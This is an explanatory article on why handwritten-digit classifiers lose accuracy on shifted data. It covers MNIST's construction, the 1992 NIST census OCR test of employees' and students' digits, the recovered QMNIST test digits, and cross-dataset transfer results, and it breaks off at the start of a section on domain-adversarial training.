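# Why handwritten-digit classifiers lose accuracy on altered and hand-drawn digits

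## Digit classifiers, the MNIST images and the ways an input can differ

A handwritten-digit classifier is a program that assigns an image of a single digit to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Banks have used these programs to read checks since the 1990s, and researchers commonly use the task to compare learning methods. The usual test bed is MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images that dates from around 1994 and contains the handwriting of US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on the test images before 2000. The same kinds of program make many more errors when someone moves the digit a few pixels, adds noise to the image or draws the digit on a screen. These errors can have several causes, and telling them apart requires knowing what a classifier computes and how MNIST images are made.

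### From pixels to an answer

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers, each a grey level from 0 to 255 (full ink). It turns them into ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The simplest version is the linear classifier, which served as a baseline for LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, a comparison of many methods on MNIST. Its score for digit $k$ is

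$$s_k(x) = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_{k,i}\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{k,i}$ is a weight and $b_k$ is a constant. Ten digits with 784 weights and one constant each make 7,850 adjustable numbers. A positive weight means that ink at that pixel counts towards the digit, a negative one that it counts against. Each weight belongs to one fixed position in the grid, so a stroke that moves two pixels to the left meets a different set of weights. This classifier misread 12% of the test images.

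Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from labelled images and a loss function $L$, which gives a large number when the scores are far from what the label requires and a small one when they are close. The quantity to reduce is the average loss over the $P$ training images,

$$E(W) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} L\big(y_p, F(x_p, W)\big)$$

where $W$ stands for all the weights, $F$ for the classifier's output, and $y_p$ for the correct label of image $x_p$. The program works out how $E$ would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it: $W \leftarrow W - \epsilon\,\partial E/\partial W$, with $\epsilon$ a small step size. In practice it estimates this direction from one image or a few at a time, and goes through the whole training set repeatedly.

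A low average loss on the training images matters little in itself. LeCun and colleagues care about the error rate in the field, which is estimated with a separate test set. The more closely the test images resemble those in the field, the better the estimate. MNIST's test digits were written by different people than its training digits, but both sets come from the same two groups of writers and were processed in the same way.

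More accurate classifiers add layers between the pixels and the scores. In a fully connected network, each unit of the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all 784 pixels and passes the result through an S-shaped function. The next layer takes these results as its input. A network with 300 such units has about 238,000 weights, and it misclassified 4.7% of the test images. The design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the network would train just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same fixed order.

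A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The first layer of LeNet-5, the best-known network in the 1998 comparison, has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter has 25 weights and a constant, so the layer has 156 adjustable numbers. Sliding a filter across the image produces a map of where a feature, such as the end of a stroke, occurs. The next layer averages each map over 2-by-2 blocks, which halves its resolution. A second round of filtering and averaging follows, and then layers in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights, a quarter of the number in the 300-unit network, and its error rate was 0.95%.

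The design of a convolutional network makes it only partly invariant to a digit's position, where invariance means that the answer stays the same when the input changes in a given way. When the digit moves, the map of features moves with it. The averaging steps then blur small differences in position, but the weights in the last layers are still tied to particular places in the map. LeCun and colleagues wrote of "some degree" of invariance in one place and a large degree in another. They also said that invariance to position comes automatically from repeating the same weights across the image, although by their own account the map of features still moves with the digit.

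### How a scan becomes an MNIST image

The originals are black-and-white scans, 128 by 128 pixels, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The following steps, called preprocessing, turned each scan into the image the classifier receives.

1. Crop the scan to the digit and scale it to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, keeping its proportions. A tall, thin 1 fills the height of the box and little of its width.
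2. Smooth the result to grey levels. Where a stroke covers only part of a pixel in the smaller grid, that pixel takes an intermediate value.
3. Compute the centre of mass of the ink, and place the digit in a field of 28 by 28 pixels so that this point lies at the middle.

The centre of mass is the average position of the pixels weighted by their grey level. Its row is $\sum r\,x_{r,c} / \sum x_{r,c}$, summed over all rows $r$ and columns $c$, and its column is calculated the same way. Centring a digit on this point differs from centring its outline. A 6 has most of its ink in the lower loop, so it sits higher in the image when centred by mass than when centred by outline.

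The published recipe left out many details. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt the procedure by trial and error, comparing their output with the real MNIST images until the two agreed almost pixel for pixel. They found, among other things, a rounding error in the third step that leaves the average centre of mass in MNIST half a pixel from the true middle of the image, an offset no human reader would notice. When they trained on correctly centred images, performance on the standard test set was substantially worse. So a classifier's weights fit the conventions of the preprocessing as well as the shapes of the digits.

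Images can therefore share MNIST's 28 by 28 format and still differ in how much of the image the character fills. *EMNIST* (2017), a larger collection that draws on the same NIST scans and adds letters, also uses 28 by 28 images, but its conversion lets each character fill as much of the image as possible, while MNIST's keeps it within the 20-pixel box. The images produced by a program that accepts drawings on a screen can differ from MNIST's in this and other ways.

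### A change in the images and a change in their meaning

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label. $P(x)$ is how often a source of digits produces each image, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given the image. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training images and the one that produces the images in use, and it can affect either quantity. The standard names, defined in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), are covariate shift when $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not, and concept shift when $P(y \mid x)$ changes but $P(x)$ does not. A change of brightness or contrast is the standard example of covariate shift in images, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it as one.

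The label of a digit can be given a probability, even though the writer presumably meant only one digit, because some marks can be read as more than one. Much of the theory assumes a fixed rule from image to label, which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises as an oversimplification because real labels contain noise. Wilkinson, Garris and Geist had already proposed probabilities for handwriting in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training* (1992), which describes how NIST labelled the student digits that later went into MNIST. In their proposal, each image has ten probabilities, one per digit, which sum to 1 and are taken over a given set of writers and readers. For most images one of the ten is practically 1, but they showed that four well-chosen marks could stand for all ten digits: one for 1 or 7, one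 for 3 or 5, one for 4 or 9, and one for 0, 2, 6 or 8.

With both quantities in hand, the error rate of a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{error} = \sum_x P(x)\,\big[1 - P(f(x) \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the classifier's answer to image $x$ is wrong, and $P(x)$ weights that image. The error can therefore rise because the source produces more images that the classifier already handles badly, or because the correct answers have changed.

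The crossed seven, with a short bar through its stem, illustrates the first case. Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, noted that it was far more common among the students than among the census employees. If nearly everyone reads it as a 7, whoever wrote it, then $P(y \mid x)$ is the same for both groups and only $P(x)$ differs. But training minimises an average error, and a form that appears in only a handful of training images barely affects that average. Grother noted that the weights of a neural network therefore represent such rare patterns only weakly. As a hypothetical example, if crossed sevens are 0.1% of the images and the classifier misreads half of them, they add 0.05 percentage points to its error rate, which is too little to notice. If they are 3% of the images in use, the same weakness adds 1.5 points.

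The mark that can be a 1 or a 7 might mean 7 nine times out of ten in one population and only four times out of ten in another (again invented numbers). A classifier that always answers 7 would then be wrong on 10% of these marks in the first population and 60% in the second, although the images are identical. More images from the second population would reveal the problem only if they came with labels or the context in which each digit appeared.

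Real changes often mix the two, and sometimes the distinction can't be applied. If a drawing program produces hard-edged strokes that never occurred in the NIST scans, the training source has no $P(y \mid x)$ for those images, because it never produced them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls the usual definition of a change in $P(y \mid x)$ ill-defined in this situation, and instead compares pairs of different images, one from each source. For digits, a simpler substitute is to ask people what they read.

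### Three measures of accuracy

The experiments on digits use three measures of accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set them side by side in work on photographs of objects, and they carry over to digits unchanged. Let $D$ be the source of the training images. Ordinary accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on a fresh image from that source:

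$$A_{\text{source}} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

Now let $C$ be a set of corruptions, meaning alterations such as noise, blur or fog that someone applies without reference to the classifier under test. The average accuracy over corruptions is

$$A_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(c(x)) = y\big]\Big]$$

An average score across corruptions depends on which corruptions it includes and how it weights them. Ideally the weights would match how often each corruption occurs in use, but this is rarely known. An average can also hide very low accuracy on a single corruption. A classifier that scores 99% under fourteen corruptions and 10% under a fifteenth still averages 93%.

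Worst-case accuracy considers every alteration $\delta$ up to a size limit $b$, and counts an image as correct only if the classifier survives them all:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le b\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of 784 changes, one per pixel, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ measures its size, for instance as the largest change to any single pixel. The formula in Hendrycks and Dietterich instead places the minimum over $\delta$ outside the probability. Read literally, that means finding the one alteration that does the most damage when added to every image. The two formulas can give very different accuracies. If there are ten images and ten alterations, each of which makes the classifier misread a different image, any single alteration leaves accuracy at 90%, while choosing an alteration for each image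 brings it to zero. An adversarial example is an image altered within a stated limit to make a particular classifier err. Because the alteration can be chosen separately for each image, the formula with the minimum inside the probability is the relevant one.

All three are percentages close to 100 for a good classifier on easy images, and in that range a small drop in accuracy can mean a large proportional increase in errors. When accuracy falls from 99% to 90%, errors rise tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100. The same nine-point drop from 60% to 51% increases errors by less than a quarter. For reading a five-digit postal code, the increase in errors reflects the practical effect better than the drop in accuracy does. If errors are independent, a classifier with 99% accuracy gets the whole code right 95% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy does so 59% of the time.

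Small differences in error rate may be due to chance. Yadav and Bottou calculate that a 1% error rate on 10,000 images carries an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points either way. They also recovered the 50,000 digits that MNIST's makers had prepared for the test set but never distributed. A version of LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test images and 1.08% on the recovered ones, with margins of error that just overlap. New digits of the same kind can be expected to change the error rate by roughly this much, which is far less than a drop to 90% accuracy.

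### When a wrong answer is a failure

Both formulas for altered images compare the classifier's answer with the label $y$ of the original, which makes sense only if the altered image still shows a $y$. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, a 1 with an added stroke may be a 7, and any digit blurred enough is unreadable. People would misread such images too, so a wrong answer counts as the classifier's failure only if people still read the digit correctly after the alteration.

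The version of LeNet-5 that also trained on distorted copies of the digits misread 82 of the 10,000 unaltered test images. LeCun and colleagues printed all 82 and judged some ambiguous and others clear to a human reader but written in a style that was under-represented in the training set. Only the errors on clear digits are evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

It is hard to establish which digit people see in an image. When NIST's staff checked the student digits, they looked at screens of up to 1,024 images that a program had already sorted as the same digit, such as four. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected that the staff missed some nines because all the images around them were fours. They called an accuracy figure for isolated characters meaningless without a measure of human performance on the same characters, shown one at a time and without context.

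## The 1992 census test: new writers, higher error

A 1992 competition showed how much accuracy classifiers can lose when the writers change, although its organisers had not set out to measure that. The US Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting, and in the late 1980s it asked NIST to help check the claims. The two agencies then invited organisations with strong systems to test them on the same characters, which had already been cut out of their forms and were presented without context. Twenty-six organisations from North America and Europe returned answers. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) gives all the scores.

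### Employees' digits for training, students' digits for the test

NIST sent the participants two CDs. The first, Special Database 3 (SD3), held more than 300,000 labelled characters they could train on. These came from forms that 2,100 of 3,400 permanent census field workers filled in and returned. The second, Test Data 1 (TD1), followed a few weeks later without labels. Its 58,646 digits and roughly 24,000 letters came from 500 high school students, who filled in similar forms in class.

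TD1 is also called Special Database 7, or SD-7. LeCun and colleagues call it SD-1 in their description of MNIST, but Yadav and Bottou point out that this is a mistake, since SD-1 is an earlier NIST release.

Error rates on the TD1 digits ranged from 1.56% to 20.72%, and 24 of the 46 entries were below 5%. The best entry, OCRSYS, came from OCR Systems, Inc. The runner-up, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, made about twice as many errors (3.16%).

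For comparison, one person classified the first 10,000 TD1 digits at about two per second, without seeing the labels, and got 1.57% wrong. The comparison with OCRSYS's similar error rate is inexact, because the OCRSYS figure covers all the digits and another reader or a slower pace might have given a different human score. NIST later ran a few more studies of human readers, which suggested that people were still better at digits when they had to answer every time (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996, *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*).

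Illegible handwriting can't explain an error rate of 5% or 10%, because a person in a hurry could read more than 98% of these digits one at a time. A comparison of two systems supports this. AEG, a German company, trained its system on SD3, and the system misread 3.4% of the TD1 digits. The share of digits that AEG and OCRSYS both got right, as reported by Wilkinson and colleagues, implies that OCRSYS correctly classified about three quarters of the digits AEG missed.

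Most participants had an error rate below 0.5% on their own training images. Any system does better on images it has trained on, so the jump to 3% or 5% on TD1 doesn't prove that the new writers caused the extra errors. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the writers either, because participants could train on whatever they liked and nobody supervised their runs. Systems trained on SD3 alone generally did worse than those with additional or different data, but the systems also differed in method.

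### One classifier, two groups of writers

Most participants said the TD1 digits seemed different from the SD3 digits and harder to recognise. One participant suggested a cross-validation study, which Patrick Grother carried out at NIST. Cross-validation means splitting a collection into parts and, for each part, training a classifier on the others and testing it on that part.

Grother took 500 writers from each group and divided them into ten blocks of 50. He measured error within a group by training on nine blocks and testing on the tenth, repeating this until each block had been tested once. He measured error across groups by training on 450 writers from one group and testing on all ten blocks of the other. Every error rate therefore comes from training on 450 writers, none of whom wrote any of the test digits.

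His classifier was a relative of the nearest-neighbour method, which stores the training digits and gives a new image the label of the ones most like it. It first reduced each image from 1,024 pixels to 48 numbers. Each number measures how strongly the image shows one of the patterns along which digits vary most. The classifier then compared the new image's 48 numbers, $r$, with those of every stored digit, $t_i$, and computed a score for each class $k$:

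$$S_k(r) = \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert r - t_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the stored digits whose label $y_i$ is $k$. A very close match adds almost 1 and a distant one almost nothing, and $\sigma$ (3.0 for digits) sets how fast the contribution falls with distance. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

These are the average error rates, with standard deviations over the ten test blocks:

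| | Tested on SD3 (employees) | Tested on TD1 (students) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SD3 (employees) | 1.7% ± 0.3 | 6.8% ± 0.4 |
| Trained on TD1 (students) | 3.5% ± 0.3 | 3.8% ± 0.5 |

Comparing the figures within each row, Grother found that a classifier trained on employees made four times as many errors on students as on other employees. One trained on students did about equally well on both groups, and the difference between 3.8% and 3.5% could easily be chance. His explanation was that TD1 is more varied. It contains digits similar enough to the employees' to classify them, plus forms that rarely occur in SD3, and a method that relies on stored examples fails when none of the right class is close to the new image. The total pixel variance, 637 in TD1 and 576 in SD3, is consistent with this explanation. Wilson and colleagues later made a stronger claim, describing the training digits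 as a subset of the test digits.

The result looks less lopsided when compared within each column, because training on the other group raised the error rate on both sets of test digits. If the employees' digits were simply a subset of the students', a classifier trained on students should do nearly as well on them as one trained on employees. It made twice as many errors, 3.5% against 1.7%. On the students' digits, training on employees instead of students raised the error rate from 3.8% to 6.8%, a factor of 1.8.

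The two directions differ in how hard the test digits are. The classifier misread 3.8% of the students' digits even after training on other students, but only 1.7% of the employees' digits after training on other employees. Training on SD3 and testing on TD1 adds 2.1 percentage points of error for the harder digits and 3.0 for training on the wrong writers. In the opposite direction, the employees' easier digits make up for the unsuitable training set.

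Grother wanted a measure of the digits that didn't depend on the algorithm, and a single classifier can't provide one. He told readers to disregard the absolute error rates because he had not tuned the method well. NIST's late entry used the same kind of classifier and had an error rate of 5.0% on TD1, compared with 6.8% in the table.

The reduction to 48 numbers may also have put the students' digits at a disadvantage. Keeping 75% of the variance takes 43 numbers for SD3 and 70 for TD1, so using 48 for both discards more of the variation among the students' digits. Grother thought that keeping more numbers might bring the two within-group error rates together, in which case the compression would account for some of the 2.1 points. But a neural network trained on SD3 might have lost more accuracy than this classifier did, because its weights represent rare forms only weakly.

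### Motivation, crossed sevens and the segmenter

NIST's first suggestion was that the two groups had different reasons to write neatly. The 2,100 employees had chosen to return a form to their employer, while 1,300 of their colleagues had not, but the students had no choice about taking part. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the public filling in a census form, which would make TD1 the more realistic test.

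Nobody measured motivation, though, and the results for letters on the same forms fit the idea poorly. Careless students should have produced letters, as well as digits, that were harder to classify. When the training and test writers came from the same group, the error rate on capitals was higher for students (16.5%) than for employees (14.2%), but the rates on lower-case letters were about equal (19.2% and 19.6%). Grother thought the letter results weakened the case that the writers explained the digit results, and he wrote that this hypothesis "has not been proven". However, as with the digits, training on one group and testing on the other increased the error, by roughly 3 to 6 points for both capitals and lower-case letters, whichever group supplied the test.

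Kodak's entries tested the effect of the students' crossed sevens. The company submitted two sets of digit answers, one from a system trained on SD3 alone and the other from a system trained on SD3 plus crossed sevens. The error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%, or close to 390 fewer errors. About a tenth of the TD1 digits are sevens, so if all the corrected errors were sevens, adding the crossed form corrected about one seven in fifteen. This is the clearest evidence on causes from the conference, because the two systems differed only in their training digits and were tested on the same images. Six in seven of the errors remained, so crossed sevens were a small part of the problem.

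The third possible explanation is a difference in software rather than handwriting. A program called a segmenter cuts the contents of each box on a form into single characters. NIST used an older segmenter for SD3 than for TD1, and the older one failed more often, mainly on digits that touched or overlapped. Each set of 500 forms should have contained about 65,000 digits. The older program extracted 53,449 from the employees' forms and the newer one 58,646 from the students', so SD3 had 9% fewer. If digits that touch their neighbours also tend to be hard to recognise, the older program made SD3 look cleaner than the employees' handwriting was.

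Suppose the newer segmenter had recovered another 5,200 digits from the employees' forms. By a rough calculation, the classifier would have to misread about a quarter of those digits for them alone to raise the within-group error rate from 1.7% to the students' 3.8%. That is a high rate, but perhaps possible for digits that a program had to cut apart. Grother proposed running the newer segmenter on the employees' forms and repeating the comparison. Until then, he warned, the finding that SD3 was cleaner applied to the extracted digits and not necessarily to the forms.

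After the conference, AEG reran the digit test with its own training data in place of SD3, and its error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%. SD3 was therefore not the best available training set for these students' digits, but the reason is unclear, because a company's internal collection can differ from SD3 in size, writers and image preparation. Better methods could help as much as better data. NIST also made what it called simple changes to one of its systems after the conference, and the error rate dropped from 7.7% to 5.0%, a larger gain than either Kodak or AEG got from new training digits.

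### How MNIST combined the two groups

Some participants wanted NIST to split TD1 into a training part and a test part. Another request was for two tests in future, one with test characters from the same distribution as the training characters and one with characters from a different distribution, since both situations occur in practice. A third suggestion was to tell participants where the writers came from, so that a system could use "Handwriting Dialects".

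MNIST provides only the first kind of test. Christopher Burges of AT&T Bell Laboratories, who had sat on the conference committee, later made MNIST with Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes. They built its training and test sets to have similar distributions.

1. Sort the TD1 digits by writer. Put the first 250 students in the training set and the other 250 in the test set, which gives each nearly 30,000 digits.
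2. Fill the training set up to 60,000 with employees' digits from the beginning of SD3.
3. Fill the test set up to 60,000 with employees' digits from further on in SD3, starting at number 35,000.

The makers then cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because computers of the time handled the full set slowly.

A classifier trained on MNIST has therefore learned from both kinds of handwriting in roughly equal amounts, so its score measures how well it reads digits by new people from two familiar groups. The 1992 competitors who trained on SD3 were tested on a group missing from their training data, a difficulty that MNIST's design removes. A classifier with an error rate below 1% on MNIST could have a much higher one on a third group of writers, and the MNIST test set can't measure that.

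The reduced test set also includes few employees. Yadav and Bottou traced the images back to their writers and found that the first 5,001 seem to be a random selection of the 250 students' digits. The other 4,999 are consecutive images from SD3, written by only 48 employees, about 104 digits each. Yadav and Bottou weren't much worried by the small number of employees, because their digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error.

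The students' half accounts for most of the errors. If a classifier with an overall error rate of 0.82% made no mistakes on the employees' digits, its error rate on the students' digits would be 1.64%. The published score is an average over an easy half and a harder half. MNIST's makers chose that mix, and it doesn't reflect how often either kind of handwriting appears in practice.

### The 50,000 recovered test digits

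By 2019 researchers had used the same 10,000 test images for about 25 years, and many suspected that the scores overstated the classifiers' accuracy. Someone who tries many methods and settings and keeps whichever does best on a test set will partly select for luck on those images. Yadav and Bottou made it possible to check for this by reconstructing the 50,000 undistributed test digits, under the name QMNIST. These digits come from the same two groups of writers in nearly the same proportions, and researchers had never used them to choose between models.

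The classifiers in the following table trained on the ordinary MNIST training set, except for the three combined networks, which trained on an augmented version with altered copies of the digits added:

| Classifier | Error, official 10,000 | Error, recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, 3 neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network, 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
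| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks with many more layers than LeNet-5.

Every classifier did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but overuse of the official images is only one possible reason. The nearest-neighbour method has very little to adjust except the number of neighbours, and three was the best choice on both test sets. Its error rate still rose by 0.24 points, almost as much as LeNet-5's 0.26. The recovered digits may simply be a little harder, for instance because they include the writing of many more than 48 employees. That could also explain why every classifier got worse, since all of them were tested on the same two sets. Yadav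 and Bottou's margins of error also treat each digit as an independent sample, which is doubtful when one person wrote a hundred of them.

The order of the classifiers barely changed. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, as did LeNet-5 and another convolutional network with nearly the same score, and the combination of three networks stayed first. Yadav and Bottou attribute this stability to comparing classifiers on the same digits. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that the first classifier gets wrong and the second gets right, and $n_{21}$ the number for which the reverse holds. Images on which both are right or both are wrong drop out of the comparison. The first classifier is worse, with 95% confidence, if

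$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ \ge\ 1.7\,\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

Four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to show that one classifier is worse than another. In one example, the first classifier makes 200 errors and the second makes 170. The first misses 40 images that the second gets right, and the second misses 10 that the first gets right. The conclusion that the first is worse would hold up even if this were one of about 4,500 such comparisons on the same test set. The absolute error rate is much less certain. After just 50 experiments, the margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate grows to half a percentage point either way, which is too wide to tell the two classifiers apart.

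Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shifting data distribution is "far more dangerous" than an overused test set whose distribution is adequate. Their experiment measures only the effect of overuse, because the recovered digits have the same origin as the official ones. Grother's table shows the effect of a shift: his nearest-neighbour classifier made four times as many errors when it went from employees' digits to students'. The nearest-neighbour classifier in the 2019 study made 8% more errors on the recovered digits, and the largest proportional rise in that study's table was 43%, for VGG-11. Part of Grother's increase came from the students' digits being harder, but training on the wrong group by itself raised errors by 80%.

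So the comparison supports them, at least for a classifier that moves from the employees to the students, but not for every change of writers. Grother's student-trained classifier did no worse on employees than on other students, so anyone who checked only its error rate after that move would have noticed nothing wrong. The stable ranking may not hold for new writers either. The argument from shared test images explains why a classifier that beats another on the official digits usually also beats it on more digits of the same kind, but its lead could depend on forms that another group rarely writes. Yadav and Bottou trained all their models on the mixture of both groups, so they report no figure for a modern network trained on the employees alone and tested on the students.

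## Training on one digit collection and testing on another

The employees and students in the 1992 test filled in similar forms for the same agency. Other digit collections differ in much more than their writers, and researchers use them to measure how well a classifier handles images unlike those it was trained on. They train the classifier on one collection, the source, and test it on another, the target, which contains the same ten digits. One convolutional network trained on MNIST correctly classifies 99% of MNIST's own test digits but only 59% of the digits from old Swedish church records.

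### Five collections

USPS contains handwritten digits from US postal envelopes, split into 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, each 16 by 16 pixels in greyscale. Of the collections described here, it looks the most like MNIST, with light digits on a black background, although *VirDA* (2025) notes that its writing styles are unconstrained. Some of its digits are hard for people too, with a reported human error rate of 2.5%.

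SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of colour photographs cropped from Google Street View, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing. Most house numbers are manufactured, so SVHN differs from handwritten collections in the kind of digit as well as the kind of image. *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) also reports that MNIST has cleaner backgrounds and centred digits, and that the two collections differ in colour and texture.

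MNIST-M is an artificial collection that Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, made by blending MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and each colour channel $k$, the new value is

$$I^{\text{out}}_{ijk} = \big|I^{\text{digit}}_{ijk} - I^{\text{photo}}_{ijk}\big|$$

The photograph stays unchanged where the digit has no ink. Its colours are inverted where the ink is full (255), so a stroke is dark on a light patch and light on a dark one. A stroke on a mid-grey patch with value 128 gets the value 127 and is almost invisible. Ganin and colleagues judged that people could still clearly distinguish the digits and would find the task only slightly harder than reading the originals.

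The digits in ARDIS come from Swedish church records of 1895 to 1970. Priests wrote the records with various dip pens and inks, in styles that include copperplate and Gothic, and the images were taken with digital cameras instead of a scanner. The makers of ARDIS cut out 7,600 isolated digits by hand, 760 of each digit, and removed stains, ruled lines and parts of neighbouring digits. They also produced a version in MNIST's format. Their description of that version covers size and background but doesn't mention centring each digit by its centre of mass.

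### Accuracy without adaptation

The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained only on the source. The figures come from Ganin and colleagues, ARDIS's makers and three other papers: *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017), *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) and *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026). ViT-S is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

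| Classifier and paper | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST | SVHN → MNIST | MNIST → MNIST-M | MNIST → ARDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Ganin and colleagues | | | 54.9% | 52.3% | |
| LeNet variant, Tzeng and colleagues | 75.2% | 57.1% | 60.1% | | |
| Network after Ganin's design, Kim and colleagues | 63.4% | 60.4% | 59.6% | | |
| Convolutional, *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* | 85.7% | 94.3% | 68.7% | | |
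| ViT-S, same paper | 94.0% | 54.2% | 70.3% | | |
| Convolutional, ARDIS's makers | | | | | 58.8% |

A convolutional network trained on 6,600 of the Swedish digits correctly classified 98.6% of the ARDIS test digits, so most of the digits that the MNIST-trained network missed could be recognized by a program trained on such handwriting. The MNIST-trained network mostly failed on 2, 6, 7 and 9. For example, it misclassified twos as fives and eights. Other methods did worse, and the lowest accuracy was 17%, from a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on USPS.

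ARDIS's makers also trained a network on both collections together, and it scored 99.34% on a combined test set of 10,000 MNIST images and 1,000 ARDIS images. Because most of the set is MNIST, the network trained on MNIST alone would average 95.5% on it, despite scoring 58.8% on ARDIS. But the jointly trained network made only about 73 errors, so even if all of them were on ARDIS digits, it read almost 93% of those digits correctly. Adding labelled examples of the new handwriting to the training data therefore recovered most of the loss.

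### Why the figures for one pair disagree

For USPS to MNIST, the accuracies range from 54% to 94%, partly because the amount of data differs. Tzeng and colleagues followed an older protocol for these two handwritten collections and sampled only 2,000 images from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS, a quarter of the USPS training set. For SVHN to MNIST, they used the full training sets.

The choice of network matters at least as much. In *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy*, the convolutional network beat the transformer by 40 percentage points from USPS to MNIST but lost to it by 8 from MNIST to USPS. The transformer scored 96.7% on USPS itself, so it had learned that collection, but it must have relied on something in those images that MNIST lacks. Its accuracy on USPS did not indicate that it would do poorly on MNIST.

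The same problem affects the choice among settings of a single method. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that picking the model with the lowest source error works poorly for adaptation from SVHN to MNIST. Two teams can use the same method, choose models with equally low source error and publish different target accuracies. Results also vary by chance. Kim and colleagues give a spread of 5.7 points either way for their unadapted USPS to MNIST result.

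Preprocessing may also lower accuracy. A 16 by 16 USPS image has to be enlarged to fit a network built for MNIST, and the enlarged digit may fill the grid or sit inside a margin like MNIST's. Classifiers are sensitive to much smaller differences, such as the half-pixel offset in MNIST's centring.

### Direction and variety

Digit classifiers transfer much better from SVHN to MNIST than from MNIST to SVHN. Ganin and colleagues got 54.9% accuracy on MNIST with a network trained on SVHN, but only about 25% on SVHN with one trained on MNIST. They had expected this difference because SVHN is more diverse. A network trained to find digits among shadows, colours and clutter learns features that still work on a plain background, while training on MNIST doesn't teach a network to ignore such distractions. Their networks' features fit this explanation, since features from the two collections largely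 overlapped in the SVHN-trained network but stayed separate in the MNIST-trained one.

SVHN is also harder to classify than MNIST, which would produce some asymmetry by itself, as it did with the census employees and students. Ganin and colleagues reached 99.4% on MNIST and 92.2% on SVHN when they trained on labelled images from the target collection. Compared with those results, training on the other collection lowers accuracy by about 45 points from SVHN to MNIST and 67 points from MNIST to SVHN, so most of the asymmetry remains after allowing for difficulty.

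Variety in the training images doesn't help much when it is the wrong kind. The convolutional network in *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy* scored 85.7% on USPS after training on MNIST and 75.4% after training on SVHN. MNIST is less varied than SVHN, but its digits are handwritten, like those in USPS.

ARDIS is another exception. Its makers, who emphasise how varied its handwriting is, trained networks on 6,600 images from either ARDIS or MNIST and tested them on the other collection. With three convolutional layers, the network trained on MNIST scored 59.5% on ARDIS, and the one trained on ARDIS scored 57.3% on MNIST. With four layers, the figures were 54.8% and 57.2%. Neither collection was clearly better to train on, as one would expect if each contains forms that the other lacks.

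Training on varied images can give high accuracy when the variation is designed to imitate the test collection. Ganin and colleagues generated about 500,000 images of numbers from computer fonts, varying position, orientation, colours and blur by hand to imitate SVHN. A classifier trained on these images reached 86.7% accuracy on SVHN, but this approach required knowing what SVHN looked like.

### Domain-adversarial training, step by step

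Domain adaptation adjusts a model to the target collection to reduce the loss of accuracy, usually using unlabeled target images. The standard method for comparison is domain-adversarial training, developed by Ganin and colleagues. "Adversarial" here refers to two parts of one network that are trained against each other, not to adversarial examples.

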